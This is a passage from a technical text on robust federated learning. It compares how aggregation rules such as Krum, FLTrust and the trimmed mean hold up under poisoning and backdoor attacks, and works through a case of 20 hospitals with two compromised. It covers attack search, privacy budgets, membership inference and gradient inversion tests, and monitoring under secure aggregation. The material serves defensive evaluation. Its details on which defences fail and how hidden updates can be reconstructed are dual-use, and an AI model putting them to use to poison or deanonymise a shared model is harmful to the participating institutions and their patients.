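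| Rule | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, photographs | Targeted success, digits | Targeted success, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Geometric median | 59.5% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 51.7% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
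| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

On the digit dataset, five well-known robust aggregation rules did worse than the plain average under untargeted attacks. FLTrust had the highest accuracy on both the digit and photograph datasets, but it requires the server to have clean data resembling the participants' data. Nearly half of the targeted attacks against it on the photograph dataset still succeeded. When participants' data differed, only FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80% under untargeted attacks.

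These averages are not a good guide, because a competent attacker chooses the method that works best rather than one at random. González and colleagues therefore rank rules by their worst result. In their example, ten honest participants with very different data faced two attackers. The trimmed mean, preceded by clipping and mixing, withstood an optimised version of A Little Is Enough but did poorly under two other attacks. Their ByzFL library creates optimised versions of attacks by trying a range of strengths and keeping the one that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest average.

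ByzFL's measure is still optimistic in one respect because, like the production study's, it uses the highest accuracy reached at any point in training. A safer measure is accuracy averaged over the last 10% of rounds, as Chen and colleagues recommend, under the most damaging attack and for the participant with the lowest accuracy.

### Twenty hospitals, two of them compromised

Suppose 20 hospitals with 5,000 patients each want to train a model with a million parameters to predict a complication. At most two hospitals are compromised, and the host must not be able to see or reconstruct patient records.

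In a reasonable first design, each hospital clips every patient's contribution and adds noise for patient-level privacy with ε = 1 over the whole run. The host then applies smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA) with f = 2, which compares 190 subsets of 18 hospitals. By the rough formula used earlier, the error from noise is about 0.002 times the squared clipping length. With only 200 patients per hospital, it would be 1.25 times the squared clipping length, and the noise would probably overwhelm the training signal.

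The hospitals should first test the system on public data, split to match each hospital's size and mix of patients. Trial runs on real records use up the privacy budget even if everyone discards the model, because the host sees the updates.

The damage depends on which two of the 20 hospitals are attackers. The hospitals can test all 190 possible pairs on a small model and repeat the worst cases at full size. The simulated attackers should know the aggregation rule, skip the privacy noise and sometimes use two different methods at once. The standard formula from *A Little Is Enough* doesn't help here because the permitted shift is again zero. A majority of 20 is 11, so two attackers need nine others, half of the 18 honest hospitals, to have values beyond their false one. The testers therefore have to search for a harmful shift.

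The margins below are examples. Clinicians should set the real ones before anyone sees a result.

| Measurement | Go ahead if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Share of complications found at each hospital, at an agreed false-alarm rate | Every hospital does better than with its own local model | Any hospital does clearly worse |
| Worst attack, at the worst-served honest hospital | Result is within 2 points of a run without the two attackers | It is more than 5 points lower |
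| Planted backdoors | Triggers cause no more errors than in a clean model | They cause clearly more |
| Membership inference on equal numbers of members and non-members | Accuracy is close to 50% | Accuracy is reliably above 73% |
| Gradient inversion on the noisy updates | It recovers nothing about a patient | It recovers any part of a record |
| Privacy loss over all runs on real records | An independent calculation confirms ε ≤ 1 | The budget runs out before the model is useful |

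If a result falls between the last two columns, the design should be changed and retested. The limit at ε = 1 is 73%, so a higher figure would prove that the noise or the accounting is wrong. A better attack might still exceed the limit, so a lower figure does not prove that they are right.

The backdoor test will probably be the hardest to pass, because the two compromised hospitals join every round. If the design fails this test, the hospitals could use the model only where a doctor checks every prediction, or not deploy it.

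### Monitoring a run when updates are hidden

If the hospitals use secure aggregation instead, the host cannot inspect individual updates. It still sees the combined update and can tell which hospitals are missing and whether any proof of length has failed. It can also test each new model on public data and save earlier versions in case the hospitals discover an attack later.

Malkani recommends monitoring results at every hospital. Each hospital can test the shared model on its own patients and raise an alarm if the model gets worse. If at most two hospitals are compromised, any three hospitals raising alarms include at least one honest one, so three alarms should stop the run automatically. A single alarm is still worth investigating, because an attack or a filter may worsen the model at only one hospital with unusual patients.

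Test results can reveal information about patients. At a hospital with 2,000 test patients, replacing one patient changes the measured accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points. Adding noise of about 0.5 percentage points to the accuracy then gives ε = 0.1 per report. If these patients are not in the training data, their privacy loss counts separately from that of the training patients.

Secure aggregation within random groups restores some of the host's ability to detect attackers. With five groups of four, at least three groups are free of attackers, and the host can see which group sums look unusual. If it forms new groups every round, a persistent attacker will keep appearing in the unusual ones. But regrouping weakens privacy. The first round gives the host five equations for 20 unknown updates, and each later round adds up to four more. If the updates barely change, the host could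 work out every hospital's update after five rounds.
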